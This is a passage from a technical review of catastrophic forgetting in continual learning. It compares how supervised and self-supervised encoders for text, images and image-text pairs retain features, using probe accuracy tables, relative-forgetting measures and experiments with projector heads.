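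| Model and test | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 93.4% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.7% | 92.1% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| BERT, sentiment | 93.1% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 56.7% |
| BERT, QNLI | 90.4% | 90.0% | 77.9% | 73.4% |

Every loss was below one point under fine-tuning. The probes lost two to four points, a small drop but in the same direction all four times. Cossu and colleagues also ran SentEval, a collection of sentence tests. BERT got worse on all ten of its transfer tasks, by one to four points, and RoBERTa got worse on nine. The models did learn from the stream, since their accuracy at sorting held-out abstracts by subject rose from about 81% to 83%. But the updates were tiny compared with the original training on Wikipedia, and small updates tend to cause little forgetting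 whatever the objective.

This half of the study had no supervised counterpart, so it shows how much two masked language models forget, but not whether they forget less than a supervised model would. Cossu and colleagues criticize earlier work on text for the same reason, since its objective is always self-supervised. They did train one RoBERTa with labels on the five pairs of subject areas in turn, and it finished at 20% accuracy over all ten areas, meaning that it got only the last pair right. But that score measures forgetting in the model's outputs, not in its representations.

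Linear probes on text show much smaller losses. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) fine-tuned BERT on five labeled tasks in sequence: news topics, encyclopedia categories, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions. Earlier work had found near-zero accuracy on the first task after such a sequence. Tao and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each task after the last one. Across four task orders, average accuracy was 75.2% to 76.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all five tasks together.

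So a language model trained *with* labels also kept most of what a linear probe can read. The two studies used different data and can't be ranked against each other, but Tao and colleagues make it hard to credit the masked-word objective alone for the small losses on scientific abstracts. Both studies started from a self-supervised model, and the general features from that first training may be what survives. (The reverse experiment, a supervised start followed by a self-supervised sequence, is missing.)

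Tao and colleagues also found that classes from the same task stayed apart in feature space throughout the sequence, while classes from different tasks came to overlap. Their probes only had to separate classes within one task, so the scores above don't measure the damage from this overlap.

Recent work on language models also finds that a model can retain knowledge its outputs no longer show, though not always by using probes. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on the first task dropped to about 10% within 150 training steps on the second, then rose to 20%. The researchers then retrained the model for one epoch on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% when they started from the model early in the second task, and to 96% when they started from the model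 at the end of it. This test is more generous than a linear probe because retraining can change the model itself. The experiment also doesn't compare training objectives.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which separates a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in the representation, uses a much stricter probe. The model first learns sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then trains on sequences that omit some of the grammar's rules. The researchers fit a probe to recover a hidden symbol of the grammar from the model's features, using only sequences that follow the remaining rules, and test it on sequences that use a deleted one. The probe scores well only if the features for the deleted rule are intact and still encode the symbol in the same way as the features for the remaining rules. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, it therefore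 scores worse even when the features have only been rearranged.

### Supervised and contrastive training on ImageNet

*Continually Learning Representations at Scale* (Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2023) tested supervised and self-supervised objectives on the same networks and data. The first experiment started with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on all of ImageNet with ReLICv2, a contrastive self-supervised method. The encoder then trained on CIFAR-100, split into 10 or 20 tasks, using either labels or ReLICv2. Each task had its own head, always trained with labels, and the encoder's learning rate was either equal to the head's or a tenth of it.

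| Encoder training | Encoder learning rate | Accuracy, 10 tasks | Forgetting | Accuracy, 20 tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | none | 79.5% | 0 | 86.2% | 0 |
| With labels | same as head | 75.6% | 13.7 | 78.0% | 15.0 |
| ReLICv2 | same as head | 76.8% | 3.3 | 83.2% | 5.0 |
| With labels | a tenth | 83.3% | 3.0 | 86.7% | 6.4 |
| ReLICv2 | a tenth | 75.6% | 3.0 | 83.0% | 3.3 |

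At the full learning rate, supervised training showed the familiar pattern of much more forgetting and lower final accuracy. At a tenth of that rate, it had the best final accuracy of the four trained versions on both sequences. It forgot no more than ReLICv2 on the 10-task sequence. On the 20-task sequence it forgot about twice as much as ReLICv2, but its final accuracy was still almost four points higher.

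The ReLICv2 rows also show that a low forgetting score does not imply good final performance. All of them finished below the frozen encoder, so continuing self-supervised training on CIFAR-100 made the encoder worse for this purpose. A few thousand small photographs per task probably added little to the features learned from ImageNet. These scores measure output forgetting, so training new probes might narrow the gap at the full learning rate.

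The frozen encoder's 79.5% was also far above the best published result for the ten-task benchmark, 63.3%. Galashov and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can't test how well an encoder keeps learning, because a pre-trained encoder hardly needs to learn anything. They therefore made pre-training itself sequential. One sequence had 100 ImageNet classes followed by the other 900. The other had the 398 animal classes followed by the remaining 602, which they call artifacts. They trained encoders on each sequence either with labels throughout or with ReLICv2 throughout, so the comparison is properly matched at the scale of full ImageNet.

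Encoders trained under either objective showed forgetting. On ImageNet's test images, which cover the old and new classes, an encoder that continued on the second part alone always did worse than one that continued on both parts. When training moved from animals to artifacts, both kinds of encoder quickly learned to recognise scenes but lost accuracy on pet breeds.

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on a varied collection of other image tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples per task. On the natural images in that collection, more epochs on the second part of ImageNet improved the self-supervised encoders and made the supervised ones worse. Supervised training did better with a small training budget and worse with a large one. Galashov and colleagues suggest that labels adapt an encoder efficiently but less robustly. On the medical, satellite and synthetic images, the type of pre-training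 made hardly any difference. The experiment included only one update, from one part of ImageNet to the other, so it can't show whether a gap would build up over many updates.

### Image-text models

CLIP is the best-known model trained on images and their captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that the positive for each image is its caption. Because captions carry human information about the picture, CLIP's training falls between supervised and self-supervised learning. CLIP classifies a photograph without a classification head, by comparing the image's vector with the vectors for "a photo of an otter", "a photo of a seal" and so on, and picking the nearest. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model is given no labelled examples of the classes.

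The text encoder therefore acts as a head, and it can go out of date in the same way. If later training moves the text vector for "otter" but leaves the vectors for otter photographs in place, zero-shot accuracy falls even though the image encoder has lost nothing. Masip and colleagues describe this drift between text and image vectors as a problem that image-only models don't have. They say it lowers both zero-shot accuracy and *retrieval* (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption).

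In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) built the largest test of sequential training for such models. They dated image-text pairs collected from the web and trained CLIP year by year, on sets ranging from 11 million to 3 billion pairs. The table compares sequential training with retraining from scratch on all the data collected so far. Retrieval scores are the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the right match first, averaged over the models from all the years. ImageNet accuracy is for the final model.

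| Dataset | ImageNet, sequential | ImageNet, from scratch | Earlier years, sequential | Earlier years, from scratch | Current year, sequential | Current year, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 17.3% | 29.2% | 42.2% | 66.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| TiC-RedCaps | 19.3% | 32.7% | 33.0% | 48.5% | 33.6% | 43.1% |
| TiC-DataComp, medium | 19.2% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 34.9% | 26.4% | 27.8% |
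| TiC-DataComp, large | 44.7% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 64.3% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The last row looks like plain forgetting. The sequential model matched the retrained one on each current year but was almost 12 points behind on earlier years. (The paper calls the earlier-years score "backward transfer", but it is an average level of performance, so a positive value doesn't mean that nothing was forgotten.) Most of the gap comes from leaving out the old data. Retraining used about four times as much computation, but a model that replayed all the old pairs on the same budget as the sequential one reached 62.1% on earlier years. On the two smaller datasets the sequential model was also well behind on the current year, so there it learned less as well as forgetting more.

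Sequential training still lowered ImageNet accuracy by about seven points on the largest runs, from 73.3% to 66.5%, so forgetting persisted despite a contrastive objective and a very large dataset. However, Garg and colleagues did not include a supervised model for comparison. Their scores are also zero-shot, so the drop in accuracy combines changes in the image encoder with drift between the image and text encoders. Linear probes on the image encoder would separate the two effects.

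Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) studied smaller, more specialised updates in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*. Their benchmark, FoMo-in-Flux, takes a CLIP model trained on two billion pairs and updates it 20 times with material from 41 datasets, including bird species, traffic signs, medical images and diagrams. Another 22 datasets, never used for training, measure how much of the model's general ability survives. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most from the updates but caused a large drop in performance on the 22 held-out datasets, with heavy forgetting in the first few updates. Two-thirds of each training mix came from the original pre-training data and earlier updates, so fully sequential training would presumably have done worse.

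Several ordinary settings changed how much the model forgot:

- Higher learning rates caused much more forgetting early on, as they did in the supervised CIFAR-100 runs of Galashov and colleagues.
- Starting the updates with the same softmax temperature that the model had at the end of pre-training removed much of the early loss.
- Larger models gave up less of their general ability for the same amount of new learning.
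- Updating both encoders worked better over a long sequence than locking either one.

The result for model size matters most for the comparison with supervised training. The deeper supervised ViT also forgot much less than the shallower one. If size reduces forgetting under both kinds of training, a self-supervised advantage measured on a ResNet-18 may shrink in larger networks, where the supervised encoder would already forget less. Roth and colleagues had no supervised counterpart either, so their work can't show whether the advantage shrinks.

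### The comparison that is missing at scale

General accounts of the field already present the advantage as a finding about large models. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), a position paper, says that continual pre-training makes models more robust to forgetting, "especially when using self-supervised objectives". The matched evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from the iNaturalist stream and the ImageNet sequences described above. Neither involves more than about a million images or a model as large as those companies deploy. Masip and colleagues wrote in 2026 that continual self-supervised training at large scale is almost entirely unexplored outside image-text models.

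Newer studies of transformers mostly lack a supervised comparison. *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2025) continued training a vision transformer without labels, then fine-tuned it on four pixel-labelling datasets, including street scenes and aerial photographs. The updated model matched or beat the original on all four. But the training used *adapters*, small added modules that limit how much a model can change, so the low forgetting is partly due to the method. Hess and colleagues included a supervised encoder alongside I-JEPA, but it was a ResNet-18 and the I-JEPA encoder was a vision transformer, so both the objective and the architecture differed.

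Supervised pre-training hardly exists for language models, because the text they train on has no class labels. Researchers can still measure forgetting in these models, and it does occur. Hess and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which language models that continued training on new text matched models retrained from scratch only when they also replayed old text. Adjusting the learning rate was not enough.

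The missing comparison is better made with images, and FoMo-in-Flux would suit it. Forty of its 41 training datasets are classification sets, and Roth and colleagues generated most of the captions from the class names, so the labels for a supervised run on the same images in the same order already exist.

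## Forgetting relative to what was learned

A matched comparison at scale would also need a fair score, because an encoder that learns little can get a low forgetting score. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Galashov and colleagues, ReLICv2 lost only about three points on old tasks but still finished below an encoder whose weights never changed. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) calls it a *floor effect*. An agent that never got good at the early tasks has almost no performance to lose, so its backward transfer looks mild.

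The floor effect matters when comparing supervised and self-supervised training because a probe uses labels. Supervised training on a task teaches the encoder the same distinctions that the probe tests, so the probe score rises sharply. Self-supervised training doesn't use those labels, and its probe score usually rises less. If both encoders then returned to their probe scores from before the task, the supervised one would show the larger drop.

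### Dividing the loss by the gain

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues proposed a correction in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, which they drafted in 2023 and published in 2024. They divide what an encoder lost on a task by what it gained from training on that task. With $a_{k,j}$ again standing for accuracy on task $j$ after training up to task $k$, the *relative forgetting* of task $j$ at a later point $k$ is

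$$\mathrm{rF}_{k,j} = \frac{a_{j,j} - a_{k,j}}{a_{j,j} - a_{j-1,j}}$$

A value of 0 means the encoder kept everything it gained, and 1 means it is back where it was just before the task. Values above 1 mean it is now worse than before the task, and negative values mean later tasks improved it further.

In the invented example from the discussion of average forgetting, the encoder trained with labels lost 20 of the 50 points it gained on task 3, so its relative forgetting is 0.40. The encoder trained without labels lost 8 of the 10 points it gained, so its relative forgetting is 0.80. This ranking is the reverse of the ranking by average forgetting. The encoder trained with labels also ends higher, at 70% against 62%, but lower relative forgetting does not guarantee a higher final score.

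Some researchers divide the drop in accuracy by the peak instead of the gain. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* uses one minus the ratio of later accuracy to accuracy just after training. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) defines a forgetting rate as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 25%. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2023) argues that its measure, relative forgetting, is fairer to learners that learn more from each task. In its example, two learners have the same relative forgetting, but the one that learned less gets a lower (better) average forgetting score.

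Dividing by the peak does not change the ranking in the invented example. The labelled encoder lost 20 points from a peak of 90%, a relative loss of 0.22, and the other encoder lost 8 points from a peak of 70%, a relative loss of 0.11. The peak is a reasonable divisor for an old head, which starts every task at chance accuracy. For a probe, dividing by the peak counts accuracy from before the task as something learned during it. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* notes that the field has not settled on a concept of representation forgetting, so readers need to check what a paper divides by when it reports "relative forgetting".

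### Old heads and probes on MiniImageNet

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 tasks in turn and held out the last to test how useful the learned features were for a new task. They repeated this with five random assignments of classes to tasks. The main experiments used cross-entropy with strong image augmentation and no protection against forgetting.

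On the sixth task, old-head accuracy and probe accuracy both peaked just after training on that task, then fell to roughly their levels just before that training. During the first five tasks, the head's accuracy on task six stayed at chance, while the probe's was already high and kept rising. The probe therefore lost far fewer points than the head, but a similar share of what it had gained from training on task six.

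One task after training, relative forgetting was as high for the probe as for the old head on every task. For early tasks, the probe's relative forgetting then levelled off while the old head's kept growing. For later tasks, the representation lost at least as large a share of what it had learned as the old head did.

Davari and colleagues concluded that representation forgetting under plain supervised training "is not as catastrophic as other metrics suggest". In a direct response, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what to call them. Citing McCloskey and Cohen as well as Ratcliff, they argue that *catastrophic* always referred to the rapid and drastic loss of something the network had learned, so losing knowledge that the encoder had before the task, or could have got from other tasks, doesn't count.

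The study also reinterprets Davari and colleagues' finding that wide networks kept higher probe accuracy than narrow ones. In an early draft of the study, a ResNet-18 of twice the usual width began each task with better features, so it still scored higher after losing most of what the task had taught it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, by contrast raised the accuracy just after a task, but the encoder then forgot faster.

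In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) independently found the same curve. They trained a ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-100 and tracked the accuracy of a probe for the fifth task over five runs. Accuracy quickly fell to its level from before the encoder trained on that task. They also tested the probe on unusual training images, which a network normally classifies correctly only if it has seen those exact images. Probes on encoders that had trained on other tasks still classified many of these correctly, so even success on a task's unusual images is poor evidence that the encoder remembers the task.

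### Leaving one task out

Relative forgetting compares an encoder with earlier versions of itself. Later tasks can improve the features for task six while the encoder is forgetting task six, and the probe measures only the net result. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder, the *exclusion* encoder, on the same sequence with one task removed. It can't have forgotten the missing task, and it benefits equally from all the others. If the full-sequence encoder scores no better on that task, then training on it had no lasting benefit.

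The table gives probe accuracy on four tasks at the end of the sequence. For comparison, it includes an encoder trained only on the last task, for as long as the whole sequence took, and one trained on all the tasks jointly.

| Encoder | Task 1 | Task 6 | Task 11 | Task 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 74.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Sequence without the tested task | 75.2% | 76.3% | 74.8% | 75.3% |
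| Last task only | 72.7% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 71.4% |
| Joint training | 87.3% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 89.4% |
| Full sequence minus exclusion | −0.6 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +3.1 |

Just after training on a task, the probe scored 86.0% on average. By the end, its score on these four tasks had fallen nine points to about 77%, while encoders that had never seen the tasks scored about 75%. Training on a task therefore raised accuracy by ten points or more at first, but only about one and a half points of that gain remained at the end.

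The standard errors on the two sequential rows are about one to three points, so the differences for tasks 1, 6 and 11 could all be zero. Task 16 shows the clearest benefit, probably because only three tasks came after it. The early draft has a similar result on CIFAR-100, where the seventh of nine tasks kept an advantage of 4.1 points and the first, third and fifth kept 0.5 to 1.9 points.

A difference near zero can mean that the encoder learned something specific to the task and then lost it, or that the task taught it nothing that the other tasks didn't also teach. For cross-entropy, the training curves show that the first explanation is correct, because the gap between the two encoders was large right after the task and closed over the next few tasks. An encoder can still be useful for the task when the difference is near zero. The exclusion encoder had a probe score of 75% on five classes,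 well above chance, using only features learned from other tasks.

The test is expensive, since every task tested needs its own run through the sequence. (Marczak and colleagues ran a cheaper version on pairs of datasets, where supervised encoders with a projector kept the most.)

### What forgetting costs on new tasks

Losing features would matter little if they were useful only for the task on which they were learned. Zhang, Dou and Wu had concluded in 2022 that forgetting was largely a separate issue from learning good representations. To test that conclusion, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues needed an encoder that learns exactly like the sequentially trained one but never forgets.

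They built the ensemble of saved copies that Hess and colleagues reused in 2026, and fitted one probe to the copies' joined features.

After the first task, the sequential encoder and the ensemble both scored about 64% on the twentieth task, which neither had trained on. After 19 tasks, the sequential encoder scored 70.4% and the ensemble 82.0%. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues call this kind of improvement *knowledge accumulation*. Because of forgetting, the sequential encoder improved only about a third as much as the ensemble.

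Relative to random weights, the sequential encoder gained 24.9 points and the ensemble gained 36.5. Together these figures imply that an untrained network scores about 45%, that the first task adds about 19 points, and that the next 18 tasks add only six. On this test, most of the sequential encoder's gain over random weights came from the first five classes it saw.

The ensemble has an unfair advantage because its 19 copies produce 19 times as many features as a single encoder. To control for this, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the joined features to the size of a single encoder's, keeping the directions in which they varied most. The ensemble still performed better. The trends also held with k-NN in place of the linear probe, and on CIFAR-100, though the effects were smaller on its shorter sequence. Starting from ImageNet weights helped little,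 because the encoder began far ahead but quickly lost its general features and followed the same pattern. This is consistent with Galashov and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, in which the frozen encoder performed well.

Replay illustrates the floor effect among supervised networks. With 20 stored images per class, the encoder forgot less but also learned less, with a probe score of 81.5% just after each task, compared with 86.0%. Its gain on the unseen task was 24.7 points, almost the same as with no protection. With 100 stored images per class, the gain rose to 30.9 points, still well short of the ensemble.

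### Barlow Twins and SupCon

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues repeat the analysis with Barlow Twins and SupCon in an appendix. Relative forgetting and the exclusion test (on tasks 6 and 11) showed trends similar to those with cross-entropy. Training on a task improved the features for that task, but the improvement faded over later tasks, and little that was specific to the task remained at the end. The ensemble also clearly outperformed the sequential encoder with both methods. They conclude that forgetting does not depend on the loss or on supervision.

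The 2023 version of the study gives the scores behind part of this:

| Sequential encoder | Just after each task, average | Unseen task, after 1 task | Unseen task, after 19 tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.0% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 78.6% | 65.6% | 73.9% | 8.3 |
| SupCon | 85.2% | 65.9% | 64.1% | −1.8 |

Barlow Twins peaked about seven points lower than cross-entropy, and its features suited unseen tasks slightly better, so it must have gained roughly nine or ten points less from each task. This is the situation the objection describes. It accumulated a little more knowledge than cross-entropy, but the standard errors on the gains are about two points, so the two may well be equal. SupCon learned tasks as well as cross-entropy did and then forgot more than it had learned. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Davari and colleagues, in whose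 runs SupCon kept improving on old tasks. The early draft mentions that SupCon's results varied widely with its settings, which may fully explain the difference.

This evidence is too weak to show that supervision makes no difference. It covers only one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins, and excludes two tasks. The relative forgetting curve for Barlow Twins was also very noisy. A safer conclusion is that Barlow Twins, too, loses most of the little it learns from each task.

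Hess, Verwimp and colleagues also explain why a self-supervised encoder can appear to forget less. Barlow Twins may learn much the same features from every task, so each new task teaches them again. This re-exposure would keep the probe's performance level whether or not the encoder could have retained the features without it. For someone who only wants a working encoder, the difference matters only when a task needs different features. The explanation fits Hu and colleagues' finding that MoCo v2 forgot more as the chunks grew less alike.

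The PCA results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Reducing the ensemble to the size of one encoder with PCA hurt Barlow Twins much more than it hurt the supervised methods. The Barlow Twins loss spreads information evenly over many uncorrelated directions, so the information from 19 encoders doesn't fit in the space of one, whereas supervised encoders use few directions and leave room. The ensemble's lead for Barlow Twins therefore depends more on its extra size, which makes it less clear how much a single encoder could gain by not forgetting.

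The choice of probe matters here as well. In the early draft, a linear probe on the unseen task gave 74.9% for cross-entropy and 75.1% for Barlow Twins, while k-NN on the same encoders gave 62.2% and 72.2%. Changing only the probe thus produced a ten-point lead for training without labels. This is cleaner evidence of the probe's effect than comparing Fini and colleagues' linear-probe results with Marczak and colleagues' k-NN scores, because one group trained all the encoders.

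### When the gain is small

Relative forgetting is least reliable when an encoder has learned little from a task, which is also when adjusting for the amount learned matters most. If an encoder gains two points from a task and later loses one, its relative forgetting is 0.5. But if the probe score from before the task is off by one point, the true gain was one point or three, and the ratio becomes 1.0 or 0.33. The same error would barely change the ratio for an encoder that gained 50 points. If the measured gain is zero, the ratio is undefined, and if the gain is slightly negative, a later loss gives negative relative forgetting. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues give this as the likely reason for Barlow Twins' noisy curve.

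Averaging the ratios of loss to gain across tasks gives too much weight to tasks with small gains. For example, if three tasks have gains of 10, 10 and 0.5 points and losses of 5, 5 and 2, the ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Their average is 1.67, which suggests that the encoder forgets more than it learns. Dividing the total loss by the total gain gives 12/20.5, or 0.59, which is a much better description.

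*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* handles the problem by calculating relative loss only for tasks that the agent learned to a set standard, and by reporting the share of tasks that qualify. The share is needed because an agent could otherwise score well by learning one task and retaining it. This remedy has a drawback for self-supervised encoders, because it excludes the tasks where the encoder gained little, and with Barlow Twins those could be most of the tasks.

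The exclusion test involves no division, so its result is in points of accuracy with an ordinary standard error, and a small gain appears as a small difference.

### Points or proportions

*Measuring forgetting*, a review of studies of long-term memory, describes how psychologists argued about the same choice decades earlier. Slamecka and McElree gave people one or three chances to study lists of words or sentences and tested them immediately, one day later and five days later. More study raised the starting level but had little effect on how much people forgot, so Slamecka and McElree saw no need to equalise learning first. Loftus replied with an analogy to radioactive material, where a large lump loses more grams per day than a small one of the same substance, although both decay at the same rate.

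However, proportions are not always better. Rivera-Lares and Della Sala, in a 2024 study of human memory, counted items lost because a proportion depends arbitrarily on the starting level. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, raised the deeper problem that nobody knows how test scores map onto the underlying memory. Ten points of accuracy near 50% may not represent the same amount of knowledge as ten points near 90%, which affects both absolute and relative forgetting. A common way to stretch the top of the scale is to convert accuracy to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the invented example, this raises the labelled encoder's relative forgetting from 0.40 to 0.52 and leaves the other encoder's at about 0.81. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.29.

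The right measure depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to keep training a working encoder on new data should count the points lost on old tasks, because each one matters regardless of how the encoder gained it. Someone who wants to know whether an objective protects what it teaches should use the relative loss or, better, the exclusion test. Someone choosing between two finished encoders needs neither. An encoder that goes from 75% to 80% and back to 76% has a relative forgetting of 0.8, while one that goes from 40% to 60% to 50% has 0.5, but the first is the better choice because it ends with higher accuracy.

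The same test applies, at least roughly, to the 2021 results of Madaan and colleagues. Their forgetting scores leave out accuracy before each task, but they can still be used to bound relative forgetting. On CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder's accuracy peaked at about 91% and fell 31 points. Guessing gives 20%, so the encoder gained at most 71 points per task, and its relative forgetting was at least 0.44. SimSiam peaked at about 85% and lost 10 points. Its relative forgetting would also be 0.44 if its accuracy just before each task was about 62%, which is quite possible for an encoder that averaged 75% at the end. SimSiam may therefore have lost as large a share of what it learned as the supervised encoder did, but it still finished 14 points ahead on the k-NN probe, and the objection does not affect that lead.

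## Supervised training with a projector

SimSiam kept its lead over a supervised encoder that had only a single linear layer between its features and the cross-entropy loss. SimSiam, Barlow Twins and SimCLR all have a projector in that place. Marczak and colleagues, whose study appeared in 2023 and was presented at a conference in 2024, added a projector to the supervised encoder and repeated the comparison.

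### The change to the network

The change is small. For each task in the sequence, the procedure goes like this:

1. Put a projector between the encoder and the classification layer.
2. Train all three parts with cross-entropy on the current task's labels.
3. Throw away the projector and the classification layer, and keep the encoder.
4. Start the next task from the encoder's weights, with a new random projector.

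The probe only ever sees the encoder's features, as it does with SimCLR.

In symbols, the loss goes from $\mathrm{CE}(Wf(x), y)$ to $\mathrm{CE}(W g(f(x)), y)$, where $W$ holds the weights of the classification layer and $g$ is the projector. A look at the gradients shows why this might matter. Let $p$ be the network's predicted probabilities, and write the label $y$ as a vector with a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. Without a projector, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

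$$W^\top (p - y)$$

The entries of $p - y$ add up to zero. With 20 classes, the loss can therefore push on the features along at most 19 directions at any moment, and those directions are the same for every image. A ResNet-18 has 512 features. With a projector the gradient becomes

$$J_g(f(x))^\top\, W^\top (p - y)$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of the projector's slopes at that image. The projector is nonlinear, so its slopes differ from image to image and the loss can push different images in different directions. The projector can also do some of the work of gathering all the dolphins into one spot, which leaves the encoder freer to keep the differences between one dolphin and another. None of this guarantees that the encoder will keep them.

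*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) gives a similar explanation for self-supervised training. It describes the head as disposable layers that protect the encoder by absorbing the extreme distortions the loss requires.

### An idea from transfer learning

Researchers first added a projector to supervised training for transfer learning, in which an encoder trained on one dataset is used on another. Self-supervised encoders had begun to transfer better than supervised ones, which was usually attributed to either the absence of labels or the contrastive loss. In *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) suspected that the projector was the reason. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on 652 ImageNet classes, mostly living things, then froze them and fitted a linear classifier for the other 348 classes, which are man-made objects.

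They began by testing each of the network's five stages separately. Through the first four stages, the supervised encoder's features suited the unseen classes better than those of MoCo v1, MoCo v2 or BYOL. At the fifth stage, the supervised and MoCo v1 features got worse, while those of BYOL and MoCo v2 kept improving. Only BYOL and MoCo v2 have a projector between the fifth stage and the loss.

Wang and colleagues then added and removed projectors. The table gives accuracy on the 348 unseen classes after 300 passes over the training data.

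| Training | Without a projector | With a projector |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| BYOL | 39.0% | 62.3% |
| MoCo v1 | 54.1% | 59.2% |

People normally trained supervised encoders without a projector and BYOL with one, and BYOL leads by eight points in that comparison. The supervised encoder leads by two points if both have a projector and by 15 if neither does. Increasing training from 100 passes to 300 lowered the supervised encoder's score from 55.9% to 54.4% without a projector and raised it from 63.1% to 64.1% with one. On 12 other image datasets, the projector added 5.8 points on average.

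Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, took this further on the full ImageNet dataset. They combined the projector with *multi-crop*, a technique from self-supervised training that takes one large crop and several small ones from each image. In some versions, they also replaced the learned class weights with class averages computed during training from a queue of recent features. One of their encoders, t-ReX, transferred better to 13 other datasets than DINO, a leading self-supervised method, and was also more accurate on ImageNet. They concluded that labels should be used whenever they are available.

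Both studies measured how well features learned from one set of classes work for another. This is the situation of an encoder just before each new task in a sequence split by class. Neither study measured forgetting, because the encoder was not trained on anything else afterwards. Marczak and colleagues tested whether the features survive the next round of training.

### Accuracy after the whole sequence

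The table gives k-NN accuracy over all classes at the end of three sequences, without any protection against forgetting. Marczak and colleagues also paired the methods with distillation. The table includes SupCon because it uses both labels and a projector.

| Sequence | Plain supervised | Supervised with projector | SupCon | Barlow Twins | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 59.8% | 65.9% | 60.4% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
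| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 45.3% | 61.9% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 40.4% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |

The projector added 6 points on CIFAR-10, 17 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on ImageNet-100. On the last two, supervised training trailed Barlow Twins without the projector but led it by 7.8 and 5.4 points with it.

Some of the projector's benefit may be an artefact of k-NN evaluation. Plain supervised encoders score much lower with k-NN than with a linear probe, so a projector might only make the same information easier for k-NN to find. That can't fully explain the CIFAR-100 result, where the supervised encoder with a projector reached 61.9% with k-NN, normally the weaker probe, while none of the encoders that Fini and colleagues scored with a linear probe passed 55.5%. It could explain the ImageNet-100 result, where 62.4% with k-NN is no clear improvement on the linear-probe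 scores of 63.1% for plain supervised training and 66.0% for BYOL. A linear probe on the projector-trained encoder would settle this.

CIFAR-10 is the exception, probably because it has so few classes per task. The five-task versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 images per task, and the images are the same size, but a CIFAR-10 task has two classes and a CIFAR-100 task has 20. A network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, with two classes, compared with 3.0 with 20. Very few features are enough to separate two classes, and adding a projector doesn't make the loss require more. The number of classes doesn't affect the Barlow Twins objective, which doesn't use labels. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, with five classes each, the supervised encoder with a projector was still ahead of Barlow Twins. If this explanation is right, the crossover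 between the two methods lies somewhere between two and five classes per task, at least for small photographs.

The projector doesn't explain everything, because SupCon also uses one and still finished 12.5 points behind cross-entropy with a projector on CIFAR-100 and about five points behind on ImageNet-100. The reason isn't obvious. SupCon directly pulls together all the images of a class, which may be a stricter requirement than cross-entropy's, and the projector may not absorb enough of its effect. Adding a projector doesn't make every supervised loss better than self-supervised training in sequence, but cross-entropy with a projector did better on three of the four sequences that Marczak and colleagues tried.

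### CIFAR-10 followed by another dataset

The two-dataset runs of Marczak and colleagues separate learning from forgetting. With the projector added, these are the figures for CIFAR-10 followed by CIFAR-100:

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 accuracy before CIFAR-100 | After | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised | 93.7% | 81.3% | 12.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 88.8% | 79.1% | 9.7 |
| Supervised with projector | 93.3% | 88.8% | 4.5 |

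Barlow Twins forgot less than the plain supervised encoder and still finished below it, because it started five points lower.

The supervised encoders with and without a projector were equally accurate on CIFAR-10 at first, so the projector did not improve accuracy on the dataset being learned. After training on CIFAR-100, the encoder with the projector lost about a third as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the one without. It was still as accurate on CIFAR-10 as Barlow Twins had been before training on CIFAR-100. This is better evidence about forgetting than the five-task scores, because the two supervised encoders had the same labels and the same starting accuracy.

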